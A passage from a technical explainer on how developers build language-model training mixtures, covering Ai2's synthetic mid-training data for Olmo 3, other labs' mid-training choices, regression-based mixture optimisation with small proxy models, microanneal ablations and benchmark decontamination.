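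Only two of the thinking-trace collections are described as covering humanities, social science or law. Together they make up about 2% of the mix, and both also contain mathematics and natural science. Ai2 had 37.6 billion tokens of traces in its pool and used 8.3 billion, but the rest came mostly from collections centred on mathematics, code and science.

### How developers make synthetic training text

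**Synthetic math problems.** MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, includes 7,500 training problems. To make TinyMATH, Ai2 had a model write 100 similar problems for each one and solve them with short Python programs. Ai2 then had the programs rewritten as conversations, either between two students or as a problem-solving discussion. The programs total 241 million tokens and the conversations 899 million.

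The method follows one that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2. That method started from TinyGSM, a public set of 11 million word problems with Python answers. Ai2 kept only programs that ran and consisted entirely of variable assignments, and added the resulting value to each line. In an invented example, the line `left = 12 * 8 - 30` would gain the note "66". A small Qwen model then turned the annotated program into prose. Running the program makes the arithmetic reliable, but it doesn't check whether the program represents the problem correctly. If the question asks how many pencils are left and the program counts boxes, the answer will be wrong even though the code runs without errors.

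**Rewritten web pages.** SwallowMath is a public dataset of mathematical web pages that a Llama model rewrote. The pages came from the highest-rated part of FineMath, and rewriting made their explanations cleaner and more compact. Ai2 liked the results, but the licence would have required any model trained on the data to have "Llama" in its name, so Ai2 ran the same instructions on the same pages with Qwen3 and called the result CraneMath. This reduced 9.6 billion tokens of web text to 5.6 billion. The Llama version was even shorter, which Ettinger and colleagues attribute to Qwen3 being "chattier".

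To make CraneCode, Ai2 took Python files from The Stack v2 and removed those that had syntax errors or scored badly under a linter, a program that flags likely mistakes and poor style. A Qwen model specialised in code then rewrote each file twice, first to follow Python's style conventions and then to improve the program itself. The procedure comes from SwallowCode, and Ai2 reproduced it with Qwen, again to avoid the Llama licence. The syntax and linter checks come before the rewriting, so they don't guarantee that the new program works or still does what the original did.

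The other half of the code in the mix is natural. Ai2 cut half of the documents into a beginning, a middle and an end, and rearranged them to train the model to supply the missing middle. Programmers need this ability when they ask a model to complete code inside an existing file.

**Questions from forums and encyclopaedias.** Ai2 selected Reddit forums on academic subjects and used GPT-4o mini to turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions in seven formats. It also used a Qwen model to write reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, under constraints modelled on the instructions that benchmark builders give human question writers. These sources cover more subjects than the synthetic mathematics and code, but turning a forum discussion about history, for example, into a multiple-choice question removes much of its argument.

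For the meta-reasoning set, Ai2 first chose seven habits of thought, then chose traces that display them: self-awareness, evaluation, managing goals, organising a problem into levels, working backwards from the goal, backtracking from a failed attempt, and reasoning about concepts. Ai2 drew on earlier findings that models improve more during reinforcement learning if they already check their work and backtrack.

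Ai2 then collected existing mathematics and programming problems with known answers. OpenAI's o4-mini annotated each with its type, difficulty, possible approaches, common pitfalls and ways to verify a solution. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini used these notes to write traces for specific tasks. In "math error recovery", for example, each trace contains a mistake based on the listed pitfalls, followed by the steps of noticing it, going back and correcting it. Other tasks involve estimating difficulty, reconstructing the steps from the final answer, or walking through a program's tests.

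These mistakes are written on request, so they may not resemble the ones a model would make by itself. The set is also small, at 0.84% of the mix. Ai2 built all the tasks from mathematics and code, though none of the seven habits is specific to technical subjects. For example, a person weighing a difficult promise also has to notice a bad assumption and backtrack.

For a related dataset, programs generated puzzles, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini tried to solve them, and another program discarded every trace with a wrong answer. Because that program checked only the answers, the remaining traces may still contain faulty reasoning.

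Anyone can download and inspect these traces, but closed models generated many of them, so repeating the procedure exactly would depend on OpenAI continuing to offer the same models.

### Data from NVIDIA and LLM360

About 9% of the Dolmino mix comes from NVIDIA's releases. The largest part is question-and-answer pairs from Nemotron-CC. Ai2 also tested that corpus's other synthetic text, including summaries and lists of facts, but left it out because natural web text did better. Ai2 also used traces from NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron collection and from OpenMathReasoning, which takes its problems from a competition math forum. Ai2 tried nine ways of rewriting part of OpenMathReasoning and preferred a light edit that improved clarity and formatting but kept all of the reasoning.

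LLM360, which trains fully open models, supplied MegaMath, a large collection of mathematical web text. The OctoThinker project had filtered some of those pages and rewritten them with Llama. Ai2 repeated the rewriting on the more recent pages with Qwen3 to produce MegaMatt, which makes up nearly 2% of the mix. A page can therefore pass through several groups and models before training, which makes its origin harder to trace even when every stage is public.

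### Larger mid-training runs

Upstage, a South Korean company, used more than ten times as much mid-training data for Solar Open, a Korean and English model with 102 billion parameters. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 1.15 trillion tokens, made up of 850 billion for reasoning, 135 billion for long documents and 170 billion from the later part of pretraining. The report labels these 64%, 16% and 20%, but the token counts work out at about 74%, 12% and 15%. The percentages would fit a total of 850 billion tokens, including about 544 billion for reasoning. One set of numbers must be wrong, so the amount of reasoning data is uncertain by about 300 billion tokens.

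Upstage synthesised about half of the reasoning data by giving hard problems to several open models. It estimated difficulty by how much different models disagreed, since models tend to agree on easy questions. It then put each problem and two to five different solutions into a single document, without chat formatting, to show the model many separate reasoning steps that reinforcement learning could later recombine.

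Upstage says about 80% of the whole mid-training mix is synthetic, which is only possible if much of the other half of the reasoning data is synthetic too. The reasoning data is 47% mathematics, 16% code and 37% "general reasoning". Upstage began shifting Solar Open's training data to synthetic text well before mid-training, raising the synthetic share from 10% in the first phase of pretraining to 64% in a later one.

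The company Reflection trained Beam on 850 billion tokens in the first stage of mid-training, then on another 100 billion, mainly to extend its context length. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the first stage was 45% code, 30% science and mathematics, 15% general knowledge, and 10% retained pretraining data. Beam's mixture changed less from pretraining than Olmo 3's did, because code and science already made up 59% of Beam's pretraining tokens.

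Microsoft chose the same subjects but rejected synthetic text for pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion in mid-training. Microsoft tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources and used no open training datasets. Where a language model helped extract text from web pages, it could keep or delete passages but not add any.

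MAI-Thinking-1's mid-training data came from its pretraining corpus, with no new synthetic source, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese reading notes on the model's technical report. The notes give a target of 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% background text. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* lists synthetic data for the later stages of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and says that Microsoft also used it in classifying and labelling the pretraining data.

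Microsoft AI argues that a model learns skills faster by imitating another model, but that skills learned this way are less robust and harder to steer in long reinforcement learning runs. Its MAI-Thinking-1 was not trained on any thinking traces before reinforcement learning, and the finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. So a model can become very good at mathematics without the kind of traces that Ai2 includes in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The result does not show that Olmo 3 would do as well without them, because Microsoft's model is far larger and had over 30 times as much mid-training data.

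| Model | Mid-training tokens | Compared with pretraining | Emphasis | Synthetic text in mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 100 billion | Under 2% | 39% mathematics and code, plus thinking traces | About 57% |
| Solar Open | 1.15 trillion | 6% | 64 or 74% reasoning data, mostly mathematics and code | About 80% |
| Beam | 950 billion | 4% | First stage: 45% code, 30% science and mathematics | Extensive, share not given |
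| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3.55 trillion | 12% | 55% code, 35% science and mathematics | No new source |

The developers disagree about synthetic text and about how long mid-training should last, but all four give a large share to technical subjects.

### Why developers favour science, code and mathematics

Technical answers are easier to check, which matters when a developer generates billions of tokens and can't read them all. Reflection starts from source material such as a textbook or a software repository, has models create tasks from it, and then repairs, regenerates or discards whatever fails verification. When it turns a research paper into a problem, it supplies the context and withholds the result, which serves as the reference answer. For command-line exercises, it confirms that the tests fail before the reference solution runs and pass afterward. Tutorials and discussions have no such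 test, so Reflection relies on other models to judge their accuracy and clarity. Developers could also use models to judge legal or ethical arguments, but they would have to trust those models' judgments.

Developers also choose data by its effect on benchmark scores. After noticing that OLMo 2 was weak in mathematics, Ai2 used a sample of 200 GSM8K questions to choose data that would correct the weakness, and it later designed TinyMATH to improve scores on MATH. For Olmo 3, it considered 25 mathematical sources and ran 80 microanneals to compare them. Because a dataset has to raise some score to be selected, much of the non-technical material consists of multiple-choice and reading-comprehension questions, for which good benchmarks exist.

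Developers also use mid-training to prepare models for reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI emphasises technical subjects for this reason, and Reflection wants the model to have practised using tools and breaking down problems before reinforcement learning begins. Ai2 fine-tuned its candidate mid-training models to see whether gains lasted into post-training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, so developers can use the same kinds of problems for training text, benchmarks and rewards.

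These are good practical reasons, but they concern what developers can check and measure, and don't establish that technical text is the best preparation for reasoning about everything else. Reflection makes a broader claim, describing its science corpus as a way to improve Beam's general reasoning. It also included some social science, along with specialised topics that other sources cover poorly. Researchers would need to test whether practice in mathematics and code carries over to such subjects, since this can't be inferred from the composition of a mix.

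## Predicting a good mixture from many small models

Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about a month and a half, so Ai2 could not compare several mixtures at full size. Instead, it trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted equations that predict scores from the mixture weights, and calculated which weights should give the best average score.

### How the method developed

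Developers first divide the pool into domains, which can be sources, topics or programming languages. With *m* domains, a mixture is a vector of weights that sum to one:

*p* = (*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*_m), with every *p*ⱼ ≥ 0 and *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_m = 1

A training run of *R* tokens then takes *p*ⱼ*R* tokens from domain *j*. The Pile's sources served as ready-made domains, but a web crawl has none, so *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted web pages into domains by content. Ai2's 24 web topics come from that work.

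In 2023, *DoReMi* automated the choice of weights with a proxy model of 280 million parameters. During training, the algorithm raises the weight of the domains where the proxy lags furthest behind a reference model, which helps keep the proxy from doing very badly on any one domain. The resulting weights also worked for a model of 8 billion parameters. DoReMi uses no benchmarks. Its goal is a model that predicts text from every domain in the pool reasonably well, whatever people later use it for.

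RegMix followed in 2024 and replaced the single adaptive run with hundreds of runs on fixed mixtures. It trained 512 proxy models, each with 1 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile (*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, 2026). A regression then predicted the proxies' scores from the proportions of each domain in their training data. Statisticians have long used the same design to optimise blends in which only the proportions of the ingredients matter. The "data mixing laws", also from 2024, assumed a particular formula relating proportions to scores and needed only 20 runs for seven domains, though with larger proxies.

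Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) give the current account of the method in *Olmix*, which they developed for Olmo 3. They compared the choices earlier groups had made and found many of them unexplained or contradictory. Each group had proposed a different kind of regression and reported that it fitted well, partly because the best kind depends on the number of runs. With 24 domains, one formula predicted best from 25 runs, while RegMix's decision trees still fitted poorly after 118.

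### The three steps

Ai2 first trains a "swarm" of proxy models. It draws random mixtures centred on the natural proportions of the pool, trains a 30-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens of each, and measures each model's bits per byte on every task. At roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, 120 such runs use less than 0.01% of the compute needed to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

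The second step fits a separate equation for each task *i*:

*f*ᵢ(*p*) = *c*ᵢ + exp(*A*ᵢ₁*p*₁ + *A*ᵢ₂*p*₂ + … + *A*ᵢ_m*p*_m)

Here *c*ᵢ is the lower limit on the task's predicted bits per byte for any mixture, and each *A*ᵢⱼ describes how domain *j* affects the task. Moving weight from one domain to another lowers the predicted bits per byte if the second has the smaller coefficient, and each further shift brings a smaller improvement. The equation has *m* + 1 unknowns, so fitting it takes at least *m* + 1 runs. Because scores are noisy, Chen and colleagues recommend at least three times that number. In their tests with 6, 12, 18 and 24 domains, the number of runs required grew linearly with the number of domains, whereas some earlier work had assumed quadratic growth.

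Fitting a separate equation to each task worked better than fitting one equation to the average. At 1 billion parameters, the mixture chosen with separate equations reached 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.774 for the mixture chosen with a single equation.

The third step is to find the weights that minimise

(1/*n*) × [*f*₁(*p*) + … + *f*ₙ(*p*)] + *λD*(*p*, *p*⁰)

subject to *p*ⱼ ≤ *kN*ⱼ / *R* for every domain *j*

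where *n* is the number of tasks, *N*ⱼ is the number of tokens available in domain *j*, and *k* is the maximum number of times the run may repeat them. The term *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another, and *p*⁰ is the pool's natural mixture. The constant *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty matters because the equations are only approximate. A solver can find the exact minimum of the predicted average, but that minimum may lie where the prediction is too optimistic. Chen and colleagues found that adding the penalty slightly worsened the predicted score but improved the actual score of a 1-billion-parameter model.

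### A worked example

Suppose a developer has two domains, web text and code, and two tasks, question answering and programming. The developer trains three proxies, the minimum for two domains. The following results are invented and are in bits per byte.

| Share of code | Question answering | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.038 | 0.897 | 0.967 |
| 20% | 1.141 | 0.673 | 0.907 |
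| 40% | 1.305 | 0.522 | 0.914 |

These equations fit the results:

question answering = 0.4 + exp(−0.5*p*_web + 0.5*p*_code)

programming = 0.4 + exp(−0.5*p*_web − 4.5*p*_code)

For simplicity, this calculation leaves out the penalty. The average is lowest where adding a little more code harms question answering as much as it helps programming. If *x* is the share of code, that happens when exp(*x*) = 4 exp(−4*x*), which gives *x* = ln(4) ÷ 5, or about 28%. The predicted average there is 0.900, lower than in any of the three runs.

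Suppose the pool holds 950 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of code, and the training run needs 1 trillion. If the developer uses each code token at most four times, code can supply 200 billion tokens, or 20% of the mix. Since the average falls steadily until code reaches 28%, the best permitted share is 20%, where the average is only 0.007 bits per byte higher than at 28%.

The choice of tasks makes a much larger difference. If the developer adds two more question-answering tasks that respond to the mixture exactly as the first does, the balance becomes 3 exp(*x*) = 4 exp(−4*x*). The best share of code then falls from 28% to about 6%, although the proxies and their scores on the original tasks are unchanged.

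### Limits on repetition

The cap on repetition matters in real corpora too. Ettinger and colleagues put the limit for a domain at roughly four to seven repeats. FineMath has 34.1 billion tokens, so seven repeats would yield 239 billion, or about 4% of Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token mix. Its share could not go higher within the limit, however valuable mathematics was predicted to be. Ai2 repeated FineMath about 4.5 times, which gave it 2.6% of the mix. A strict cap of four would have held it to 2.3%.

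The developer has to impose this limit because the harm from repetition doesn't show up in the proxies. A proxy trained on 3 billion tokens with 4% FineMath uses only 120 million tokens of it, and need not repeat any page. Chen and colleagues got the best results by including mixtures that break the cap in the swarm and enforcing the cap only in the final calculation. Restricting the swarm as well gave a worse result, probably because the proxies covered a smaller range of mixtures.

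The cap also changes the mix of other subjects. As Chen and colleagues relaxed it, the weight of software development rose steadily and literature's fell. Under a tight cap, literature mostly fills space that the calculation would otherwise give to scarcer text. But literature's low ranking is based only on the 52 tasks in the average, which cover mathematics, code and common-sense question answering.

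Training length affects the mixture for the same reason. A longer run on the same pool reaches the caps sooner, which forces the mixture back towards natural proportions.

### Updating a mix when the data changes

Developers keep adding and revising datasets while they prepare a model, and training a new swarm of small models after every change would soon take a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues avoid most of this computation by freezing the proportions among the unchanged domains and treating those domains as one "virtual" domain.

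In their example, an existing mix has three domains with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a fourth domain is added. A new swarm varies only the split between the old mix and the new domain. If the best split is 0.4 for the old mix and 0.6 for the new domain, multiplying the old weights by 0.4 gives a final mix of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. This requires setting two weights instead of four, and the reduction grows with the number of frozen domains.

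Chen and colleagues tested this on a sequence of five updates that ended with 64 domains. Running a fresh swarm after every update took 832 proxy runs and improved the average by 12.2% over the natural mixture, while freezing took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6%.

Freezing works less well when new data helps with the same tasks as old data. For example, adding a large code collection may make web pages about software development less valuable relative to other web pages, but their frozen proportion can't change. Recomputing the weights of that topic and the others affected, while keeping most proportions frozen, raised the improvement to 12.0% and took 272 runs. The best mix from this variant reached the natural mixture's final score in about a third of the training steps.

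### Results for Olmo 3 and Marin

Ai2 built Olmo 3's mixture in three rounds. It first set the weights of the web topics and the main sources. Next it optimised the balance of programming languages, holding the mix at 75% web text and 25% code during the test. Ai2 finished preparing the PDFs much later than the other sources, and added them, divided by topic, in the last round.

Ai2 tested the learned web mixture, which leans strongly towards science and software, by training 1-billion-parameter models on it and on the natural mixture. The learned mixture improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte, and the largest gain on a single task was 0.209. Scores got worse on 13 of the 54 tasks, none by more than 0.035. The new mix of programming languages favoured Python over Java and Markdown, and brought modest gains on all but two coding benchmarks.

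This procedure sets the weight of each topic. Ai2 handled the quality of pages within each topic separately, by repeating the best pages. In its tests, the two methods together beat either one alone on question answering, mathematics and code.

Marin fitted one regression over 200 buckets, each defined by topic and quality, so the resulting mixture can favour excellent history pages over mediocre science pages, for example. Held reports roughly 1,000 proxy runs, or about five per bucket, which is more than the 603 total runs that Chen and colleagues' rule would require. Marin and Ai2 have both published the data from their runs, Ai2's as the *olmix* dataset, so other researchers can refit the regressions and weight the measured tasks differently without training new proxy models.

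### The best mixture depends on the chosen tasks

Ai2 tested how much the target matters by using its swarms to calculate separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code. It then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture. The results below are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

| Training mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
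| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Chosen for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Chosen for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Chosen for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each specialised mixture was the best of the five on its own target. All three also beat the natural proportions on every target, so these aims are partly compatible. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mixture's slightly worse scores to a trade-off between several aims. That can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture chosen for mathematics beat the final one on both mathematics and question answering, and lost by only 0.008 on code. Errors in the equations may have contributed, and so may Ai2's decision to build the final mixture in stages.

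The way developers count tasks affects the result, even when the set of subjects is fixed. Chen and colleagues count each MMLU subtask and each programming language as a separate task when they take the average. Ai2's suite includes a set of Python problems translated into 17 languages. If each language counts as a task, that benchmark can have 17 times the weight of a benchmark counted once.

*MobileLLM-R2* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this effect by averaging benchmark scores within six categories and then averaging the categories, so that four knowledge tests together count no more than two mathematics tests. The categories are knowledge, science, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and code, with none for practical advice or moral judgement.

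The regression itself does not favour technical subjects. *Nemotron-CLIMB*, an NVIDIA project that searches for mixtures in repeated rounds, reports a 5% improvement over random sampling when it optimises for a single domain such as social sciences. A group could optimise for ethical reasoning in the same way, but measuring bits per byte requires a reference answer for every question, and good answers to ethical questions can differ widely.

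An average can also hide losses that a developer would not accept. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that developers should judge a data change by its combined effects on the target ability, related abilities, safety and general language modelling, and that a gain on one does not justify an unacceptable loss on another. Ai2's calculation has no such rule, so it allowed the losses on 13 tasks in exchange for gains on others. A developer could add a limit on the predicted loss for each task. Because the equations are convex, a solver could still find the best mixture within those limits.

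### Do rankings from small models hold for large ones?

The method works only if the best mixture for a small model is also good for a large one. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same mixtures, one a small proxy and the other with 1 billion parameters. They compared how the mixtures ranked at each size using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical and about 0 when there is no relationship. The correlation was 0.896 for proxies with 30 million parameters but only 0.73 for those with 1 million. RegMix had reported success with 1-million-parameter proxies, but Chen and colleagues found that the models in its public code had closer to 15 million parameters, a size that also did well in their tests.

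In a broader test, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The corpora included C4, Dolma, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and variants with different filters or with code removed. For every pair of corpora, the study checked whether the one that did better at small scale also did better at 1 billion parameters.

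When 150-million-parameter models were used to predict which of two corpora would be better for a larger model, the prediction was right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Part of the error comes from noise, since two runs on the same corpus with different seeds can differ noticeably. Rankings can also change with scale, so the better corpus for small models may be the worse one for large models. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight methods that fit a trend across several model sizes, which should in principle catch such reversals, but none made better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size.

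ARC Easy, an easy science test, gave useful rankings with very little compute, but SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every model size. Adding more tests of social judgement to the average may therefore not be enough to guide the choice of mixture reliably.

When Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by whether small models trained on them solved programming problems, the rankings were little better than chance. When they instead used the probability that the models gave to correct solutions, the rankings matched the larger models' results about 80% of the time. The same change did not help with mathematics. Small models could predict which corpus would lead a 1-billion-parameter model to give correct solutions a higher probability, but not which would lead it to produce more correct answers.

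This is a serious limitation for claims about reasoning, because Ai2 chose its pretraining mixture by bits per byte, which also measures the probability of correct answers. The evidence also comes from much smaller models than the final one. Ai2 compared learned and natural mixtures using 1-billion-parameter models trained on about 100 billion tokens, while the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Testing directly whether the results hold at that scale would require pretraining a second model of the same size.

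### Skills that small models do not show

Some abilities hardly appear in proxy models. A model of 30 million parameters can't solve a competition problem, so a swarm of such models can't reveal which text would help a larger model solve it. Data that helps only once a model has learned enough to use it will look useless, and the calculation will give it little weight. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) similarly criticizes automated mixing, arguing that tiny proxies become inaccurate for difficult mathematics and code because they have had too little training. It proposes merging the parameters of larger models trained on different data, so researchers can test many mixtures without a separate training run for each.

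Another weakness is that the mixture stays fixed, even though the data that helps a model most changes during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole course of each proxy's training, not only its final score, to predict a different mixture for each stage. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on 25 billion tokens did better across 13 tasks than models trained on RegMix or DoReMi mixtures. The method still beat RegMix with a quarter as many proxies.

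MobileLLM-R2's developers replaced the swarm with a first step that takes less compute. Without training any models, they estimate each sample's usefulness from the word sequences it shares with target text, then derive candidate mixtures from the samples they select. They train a model on 50 billion tokens of each candidate and compare the candidates by benchmark scores and by the gap between pass@16 and pass@1, which indicates how much the model could gain from later training. They prefer a mixture that raises the scores without narrowing this gap. But this measure also requires a model that can sometimes solve the problems. For mid-training, Ai2 tested candidate data on models that had already trained on a large amount of general text and could solve some of the problems.

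## Adding and removing data late in a real training run

During mid-training, developers can judge new data by the model's answers as well as by bits per byte. Mid-training is also short enough to repeat. For Olmo 3, Ai2 ran short experiments on single datasets and full-length experiments on whole mixtures. It developed the recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model.

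### Microanneals and integration tests

A standard microanneal compares two short training runs. One uses 5 billion tokens of candidate data mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and the other uses 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Ai2 needs the web-only run because lowering the learning rate can raise scores regardless of the training text. The difference in scores between the runs estimates the effect of replacing half of the web text with candidate data.

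Ten billion tokens is less than 0.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining, so Ai2 could test many datasets in parallel. It used shorter runs for small datasets. Some comparisons of many datasets had no web-only run, so Ai2 measured the gain relative to the checkpoint before annealing.

A microanneal can't show whether a gain lasts over 100 billion tokens, or whether the rest of the final mixture would have produced it anyway. For example, two collections of worked algebra might each raise a test score by ten points alone but by only twelve together. Short runs also favour data that resembles the tests, because a model can learn a question format quickly.

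Integration tests address some of these problems. In each of five rounds, Ai2 combined promising sources into a complete mixture, trained a model on all 100 billion tokens, and tested it. It then fine-tuned the model on instructions and tested it again. Between the first round and the last, the average base score rose from 49.7 to 53.1, and the mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1. The average score after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 to 37.3.

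Ettinger and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but the score for filling in missing code fell from 31.9 to 29.4 between the third and fifth rounds. Each round also changed several sources at once, so these tests can't show which source caused a gain.

Scores also vary by chance. Ai2 mid-trained the 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same mixture, with the data in a different random order each time. The two models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and 38.4 and 39.3 in code. A difference of about one point between two mixtures may therefore be due to chance. Averaging the two models' parameters raised the mathematics score to 69.7 without any new data.

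### What individual sources added

The gains below come from microanneals. MBPP is a set of short Python exercises.

| Source | Gain in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2's mathematics collection | 10.4 on MATH, 38.2 on GSM8K | The model before annealing |
| TinyMATH | 13.2 on MATH, 13.9 on GSM8K | The model before annealing |
| CraneMath | 18.5 on MATH, 27.4 on GSM8K | The model before annealing |
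| CraneCode, 5 billion tokens | 5.0 on HumanEval | The model before annealing |
| CraneCode, 12.5 billion tokens | 13.5 on HumanEval | The model before annealing |
| Questions from Reddit | 3 on MMLU | A run on web text alone |
| Questions from Wikipedia | Nearly 2 on short-answer tests | A run on web text alone |
| Meta-reasoning traces | About 14 on MATH, 14 on HumanEval, 20 on MBPP | A run on mathematics and code |

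These figures are hard to compare because the baselines differ. CraneMath's gains include whatever the falling learning rate contributed, while the gains from the Reddit questions do not.

The measured gain from reasoning data depends heavily on the set-up. In a separate microanneal, Ai2 combined the meta-reasoning traces with its program-checked puzzles and compared the result with web text alone. The MATH score rose by 7.3 points, about half the gain reported against the mathematics and code run, although one would expect a larger gain over web text, the weaker baseline. The two results don't contradict each other because the tests used different data, but neither is enough to predict what the traces would add to another mixture.

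In the same test, HumanEval rose from 7.9 to 19.5, but MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7. The Reddit questions raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 and lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2.

Ai2 also ranked its mathematical sources by gain per billion tokens. TinyMATH's Python solutions came first, at 20.7 points on MATH, compared with 4.3 for CraneMath and 1.2 for the best pages of FineMath. But the Python solutions total only 0.24 billion tokens, so the actual gain was about 5 points. Since the first tokens of a new kind of data usually help most, dividing by token count overstates the value of small datasets.

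The comparison between CraneMath and FineMath is more informative, because CraneMath is a rewrite of the FineMath pages. It raised the MATH score by 18.5 points using 4.3 billion tokens, while the original pages raised it by about 8 points using 6.9 billion. Presentation evidently matters a great deal, though the rewriting model may also have added mathematics that wasn't in the original pages.

Too much specialisation can also lower general performance. Annealing on all of TinyMATH lowered MMLU by nearly 2 points. Ettinger and colleagues call this "overcooking" and found that the drop was larger for data aimed more narrowly at mathematics tests.

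### The trade-off between technical and general data

To measure such trade-offs at full length, Ai2 trained on two deliberately unbalanced mixtures of 100 billion tokens. One had more web text, questions and instructions, but no mathematics, code or thinking traces. The other had more mathematics, code and thinking traces, some web text, and no questions or instructions.

| Test group | General question-answering mix | Mathematics, code and thinking mix | Final mix |
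|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.5 | 60.8 | 57.3 |
| Code | 11.9 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| Filling in missing code | 0.1 | 37.7 | 31.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 62.5 | 66.4 |
| Multiple choice, non-technical | 78.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Short answers and language | 72.5 | 65.9 | 73.1 |

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the final mixture is well balanced, but that depends on how much each ability matters to the developer. The unweighted average of the six rows is 56.2 for the final mixture and 55.4 for the technical one, so a developer who cared slightly more about code would have chosen differently.

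The general mixture beat the final one by only 0.7 points on non-technical multiple choice, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was probably small partly because the final mixture still contained a good deal of web text and many questions, and because the model had already read trillions of tokens of general text and had little to gain from more. Problems with worked solutions, by contrast, were mostly new to the model.

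The choice of tests also partly explains this. The non-technical group includes MMLU's humanities and social science questions, three tests of common sense, and multiple-choice versions of trivia and reading-comprehension sets. The finished 7-billion-parameter model scores 96.9 and 92.5 on two of the reading sets, so better data could hardly raise those scores. Most of the other questions can be answered with a fact or an everyday inference, so a model that argued better would score little higher on them.

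Format may also explain some of the technical mixture's loss. Removing the question data removed practice in answering multiple-choice questions, so the 7.8-point drop doesn't necessarily mean the model knew that much less about the humanities.

Ai2 also did not run the comparison that matters most for reasoning outside technical subjects. The general mixture contained no thinking traces, not even the few about law or the humanities, so the experiment compared technical reasoning with general knowledge rather than with reasoning about general subjects. That comparison would need another mixture, with traces about history, law or ethics, and a test that scores arguments as well as answers.

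### Traces, instructions and chat markers

Ai2 trained on its third-round mixture with and without thinking traces and instructions, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Together, the two improved every group of base-model tests, although single sources involved trade-offs.

| Test group | Without traces and instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
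| Filling in missing code | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Multiple choice, non-technical | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Short answers and language | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Average | 48.8 | 50.7 |

The large gain in mathematics is convincing, but the small gains are less certain. Ai2 removed both kinds of data together, so we can't tell how much the traces contributed. Ai2 also ran this comparison before removing leaked benchmark questions from its data. The instruction collection FLAN was one of the worst sources of leaks, and may account for part of the gain in question answering.

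The format of instruction data also mattered. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ai2 included these markers in mid-training, the base model began to produce them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0. With a chat layout that used ordinary text, the model scored 46.0, so most of the drop came from the special tokens. The model had not seen them in pretraining, and their appearance in its output disrupted the program that extracts answers for scoring. Ai2 left the markers for supervised fine-tuning and separated messages in the mid-training data with blank lines.

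This result shows that ablation scores can be misleading. Almost all of the drop came from scoring, so someone who looked only at the number might have concluded that the instruction data had destroyed the model's arithmetic.

### Removing leaked benchmark questions

Ai2 wrote a program called decon to find benchmark questions in its mid-training data. It samples short word sequences from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark questions. After a match, it checks the neighbouring text in both directions until too many sequences in a row fail to match. It then calculates how much of the benchmark question the document contains:

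overlap = total weight of the sequences found in both ÷ total weight of all sequences in the question

Rare sequences have more weight, because a common phrase such as "what is the total number of" says little about where a text came from. For a benchmark with questions and answers, the basic score is

0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

If a document contains 90% of a question by weight and the entire answer, it scores 0.925. The program adjusts these weights for very short questions and requires a closer match for short texts, where chance matches are more likely. Ai2 set the threshold for removal by inspecting examples.

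The first version of the program missed leaks from two reading-comprehension benchmarks, SQuAD and DROP. DROP pairs short questions with long passages, so Ai2 changed the program to compare questions, answers and passages separately.

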